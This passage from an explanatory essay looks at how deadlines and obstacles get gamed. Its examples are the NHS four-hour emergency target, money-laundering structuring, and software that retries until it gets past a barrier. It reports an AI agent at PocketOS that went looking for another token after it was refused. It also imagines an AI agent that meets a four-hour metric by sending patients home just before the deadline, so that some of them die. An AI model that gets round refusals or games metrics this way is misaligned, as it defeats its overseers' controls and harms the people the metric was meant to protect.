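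The data also leave out some of the gaming. The clock started when a patient entered the department, so the records don't show harm to someone waiting in an ambulance outside or someone whose operation the hospital cancelled. The 14% is the deadline's effect on patients inside the department, with staff and equipment held constant, not the net effect of the whole policy.

Hospitals were close to the 95% target in the years Gruber and colleagues studied. Performance later fell far below it, and in 2022 NHS England, which runs the health service, planned to abolish the target. Black (2022) opposed the plan in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*. He argued that the target matters medically because waits much longer than four hours raise the death rate among patients who need a bed. This supports the idea that waiting itself is dangerous, but the 14% estimate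 may not apply to a department where many patients wait all night, because a doctor who decides a little sooner can't save a patient an hour if no bed is free.

### Persistent evaders and software that keeps trying

The paracetamol limit depends on people giving up, so the value of a similar limit elsewhere depends on who gives up and how much harm they would have done. Suppose 100 people could misuse a service. Ninety would act on impulse and do $100 of harm each, and ten have a plan and would do $10,000 each, for a total of $109,000. An obstacle that stops all 90 impulsive people and none of the planners prevents $9,000 of harm, or about 8% of the total.

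Laundering networks are more like the ten than the 90. A second trip to a bank would hardly have deterred Da Ying Sze's network at TD Bank.

Software can be persistent without being well funded. If an obstacle stops 99% of attempts, a person who tries once and gives up has a 1% chance of getting past it. A program that makes 500 independent attempts has about a 99% chance of getting past it at least once (1 − 0.99^500). The looping accounting agent in Mandiant's report made about 30 times that many calls in under an hour.

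Someone in a crisis may feel differently the next morning, but an agent with the same instructions will usually carry on with the same task. For an agent, a delay helps only if a person steps in, as with Railway's 48-hour wait before deletion. Programmers can also make an agent stop and ask for help the first time it is refused, which makes it less persistent than most people. The agent at PocketOS instead looked for another token.

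The hospitals were persistent and well funded, so their case needs a different explanation. Waiting is part of the harm the target was meant to reduce, and one way to meet the target was to treat people sooner. Even a doctor who cared only about the deadline would have shortened some dangerous waits. Most doctors also wanted their patients to live, which limited what they would do to meet the deadline without treating people sooner. A launderer who splits a deposit shares no such aim with the bank's regulator, and splitting the deposit doesn't reduce the laundering.

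An AI agent that managed an emergency department and was scored only on departures within four hours would have the same deadline as the doctors but not their other reasons for acting. It could get a perfect score by sending everyone home after three hours and 59 minutes. Departures would bunch just before four hours, as they did in England, but some patients would die at home.
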